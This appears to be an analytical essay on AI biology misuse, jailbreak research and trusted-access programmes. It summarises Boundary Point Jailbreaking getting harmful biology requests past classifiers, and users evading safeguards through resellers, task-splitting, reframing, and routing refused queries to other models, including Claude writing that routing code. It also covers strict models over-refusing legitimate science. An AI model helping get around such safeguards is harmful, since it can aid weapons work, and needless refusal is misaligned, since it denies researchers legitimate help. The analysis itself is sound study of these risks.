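Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on tasks that required more reasoning, and a preliminary test of longer, multi-step work with Opus 4.6 showed an average loss of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore be better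 at supplying facts than at carrying out a project.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average is weak evidence about attacks that would work in practice. The important exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tried it on 25 harmful biology requests that violated the classifiers' written rules. Between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models produced the answer.

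That result qualifies the failure to find a universal jailbreak in the final bounty exercise. The classifiers withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks in that programme, but a well-resourced attacker with an automated search got past them. The written rules already covered all 25 requests, so the classifier failed because it was not robust enough. The figures do not measure how many people received dangerous information, since Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier did not block, including any that the model itself refused. An automated search would presumably also trigger many blocks before it succeeded, giving account monitoring a chance to detect it.

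Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on harmless questions and assumed it would be similar for harmful ones. They advise developers who are judging whether a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse, unless they have tested that particular model, attack and task.

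## What real use by scientists shows

Unlike people who attack a classifier for a reward, who start from a forbidden question, scientists who use a chatbot at work start from their own research. Some of that research lies close to the prohibition on biological weapons. The best public evidence about such use is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026). It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

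The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. None of them used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

### What the scientists obtained

| Research | What the classifiers did | What the user obtained | What the user concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked requests for help with a grant application | Later, help with editing write-ups of the research | Location and the content of conversations |
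| Adapting bird flu viruses to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Location and identity |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not intervene | A complete grant application | Location and identity, behind a reseller's shared account |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Intervened little | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Location |
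| Redesigning toxins | Intervened little | Help with the research and with progress reports | Location, and the identity of the toxin and viral proteins in the reports |

The classifiers performed best on the mosquito-borne virus. In May they blocked every exchange related to a funding application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated further because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. It linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

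The platform's developer knew that academic customers disliked Claude's refusals, and built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, after the developer presented the task as reducing over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and Claude then helped edit write-ups of the same research. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic does not say which competitor's model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

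The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than its stronger models could have given. Anthropic also thinks the plan was at a very early stage, though labels on the researcher's data suggested the group probably had physical samples of the viruses.

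Opus 5 gave the poxvirus researcher much more help, drafting the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers allowed this because the project was about weakening a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. If the researcher had started with Fable 5, a block might have sent the work to Opus 5 anyway.

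The classifiers hardly interfered with the venom and toxin projects, and Anthropic says this was by design. The classifiers are meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these two users were experts working on new molecules, largely with stated medical aims.

### Why few of these cases were jailbreaks

All five projects fall where the line is disputed, since people who develop vaccines and drugs do similar work. They are only weak evidence that jailbreaks succeed mainly in such areas, because few of the users seem to have needed a jailbreak. In the poxvirus, venom and toxin cases, the classifiers worked according to the rules Anthropic had set. If Claude should have withheld that help, Anthropic drew the line in the wrong place.

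The write-ups on the mosquito-borne virus come closest to a jailbreak. They described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, while the blocked application had proposed gains of function. If this wording got the project past a classifier that had already stopped it once, the classifier had a robustness failure on a disputed subject. Anthropic does not establish that the scientists chose the wording to get past the classifier. Help with editing a text is also less useful than help with designing an experiment.

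Enforcement failed most plainly on geography. Anthropic's rule against serving certain countries is clear and takes no knowledge of virology to apply, but the users still got around it, mostly through US servers and resellers.

Some of Anthropic's cases outside biology are a useful comparison because they involved aims that its rules clearly forbid. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and dividing the work between sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why the test had failed. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller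 pieces.

Both cases fit the mixed view. There was no dispute about the goal, but many of the separate pieces could pass for ordinary engineering.

### Judging intent from secrecy and affiliation

Anthropic could not determine whether any of the five biology projects served a weapons programme. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the work planned at the military institute, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times).

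The wording of the requests gave investigators little help in judging users. Anthropic argues that attackers who openly state a harmful purpose are usually unsophisticated, and that scientists in a secret programme may not know its purpose themselves. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If Anthropic is right, investigators can't clear or incriminate a user based on an innocent explanation, and have to rely on other signs, such as secrecy and affiliation.

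Secrecy is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it appears. A scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, so hiding it doesn't show whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that scientists might evade the controls to keep their work secret or just to use the best tools available. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep descriptions vague is stronger evidence, because the researcher didn't need it to access Claude. But it mainly kept information from people who would read the progress reports, and scientists can have ordinary reasons for keeping unpublished work confidential.

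Koblentz also doubts that the military institute is much evidence of a weapons programme by itself, since the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its own troops. To judge whether a project belonged to such a programme, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding, and any evidence that the country has one.

According to Volz, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report in advance, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. That goes well beyond Anthropic's own conclusion. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern pursue significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but not that Claude is currently making a biological attack imminent.

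Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin accounts because they had broken its regional restrictions, so the bans don't show what it thought of the science either. A scientist doing the same work openly in a supported country might have kept their account.

### What Anthropic could detect and chose to publish

Anthropic describes the five cases in its report as the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show how often scientists misuse AI. Anthropic can also investigate only what it detects. The platform behind the mosquito-borne virus project used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its users' conversations.

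Anthropic came closest to a wider count in a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, where it found roughly 35 research efforts. It found that most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential, though it does not say how many, although Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic selected the activity by institution, so everyone in the results had an affiliation it already considered suspicious. The sweep therefore provides no evidence about similar research in countries where Claude is available.

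Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the cases. It concludes from them that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, and it runs a trusted-access programme. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that some people were sceptical of the disclosure, and that the company has built its own biology laboratory and wants to start drug programmes. Outsiders can't check the cases while the institutions and conversations remain secret, though none of this makes them false.

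### What blocked researchers lose

Safeguards also get in the way of scientists whose aims are easier to defend. A researcher in Nigeria who was designing a vaccine against Lassa fever said that ChatGPT and Claude limited their help, while DeepSeek helped design part of the vaccine. This solution was much like the virus platform's, which was to use a model that would answer. One account can't show how common the problem is, but in tests without jailbreak attempts, strict models refused many harmless biology questions.

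Fable 5's safeguards catch "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Press coverage has exaggerated how much the model refuses. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that it rejects such queries entirely. In Anthropic's apps, a block usually doesn't end the conversation, because Opus 5 takes over by default and answers unless its own safeguards stop it. Leong's description is closer to the truth for customers who connect their own software to Fable 5, because they get no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up the switch to another model themselves.

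The restrictions still affect professionals. Anthropic's classifiers check attached files, search results and saved memory as well as the user's messages, so they can block a scientist's request because of something the scientist never typed. The user is charged even if a biology classifier stops the request before Claude produces any output. Anthropic adopted this policy to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says biology is among the categories with the fewest false alarms, but doesn't give a rate.

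Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of what these researchers miss. The company asked Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to design proteins that bind to 12 different targets, which is the first step in developing many kinds of drug. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly 50% worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical for the field. If a scientist had made the same request to the public version, it would probably have been passed to Opus 5.

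### Who qualifies for trusted access in biology

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet some users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which does not give the terms of Google DeepMind's programme.

In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which its *Request access* describes as the company's most capable model for life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves it for organisations that work to improve human health, carry out legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance controls. Under a related scheme, Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use the model to build early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

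Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By September it had enrolled the first participants and planned to open the program to more of the field.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for biological work |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements, after a check of their safety and governance | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
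| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions doing legitimate, beneficial research | A specialised life sciences model |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind for work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life sciences professionals; in September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research |

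Anthropic's protein-design results measure what the model can do, not how well the programme selects its users. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many legitimate scientists the programme turned away and whether anyone misused approved access. Anthropic's September announcement does not even give the number of participants.

The five misuse cases show why checking credentials may not be enough for any such programme. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and the poxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities. Scientists like these could probably produce the qualifications and laboratory approvals that a verification scheme requires. Anthropic was partly worried about the states behind their institutions, so a programme that keeps these scientists out has to screen by country as well as by individual. An honest scientist in an excluded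 country then can't qualify, however good their safety record.

The Irish Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI companies build on the protocols drug companies use for dangerous biological material. Such protocols would help show whether a laboratory works safely, but not what a government plans to do with the results.

### Who should draw the line

Anthropic made most of these judgements without a legal rule to follow. As Gounder notes, no US law required it to build the classifiers or publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the company credit for doing both, but objected that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires anyone to evaluate AI models for biological risks to national security. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, made a similar objection in Common Dreams, saying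 the country was counting on AI companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards. Mandatory reviews, perhaps under the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would replace the current voluntary consultations between companies and officials.

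Anthropic also wants governments to do more. In its Advanced AI Framework, published about three months before the misuse report, Anthropic (2026) asked them to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. This largely meets Inglesby's objection. It does much less to settle where the line should be, because a government could impose all these duties and still leave a company to decide whether its chatbot should help with a poxvirus grant.

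Companies have information that a regulator would need. Anthropic argues that AI providers can observe uses of their models that governments and international bodies can't. But intelligence agencies are more likely to have some of the evidence Koblentz would want, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic already shares some findings with the authorities and is coordinating with the US government on which further organisations, in the US and abroad, may use Mythos 5.1. Officials therefore have some influence over who gets access to that model, but Anthropic still writes the rules on what its public models will answer.

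Legislators who took over that task would have no agreed answer to rely on. Scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, according to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist quoted in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished. A legal rule could bind every company in a country, which would make it harder for a platform to send refused questions to a domestic competitor, but the platform could still use a foreign model or one it downloads and runs itself.
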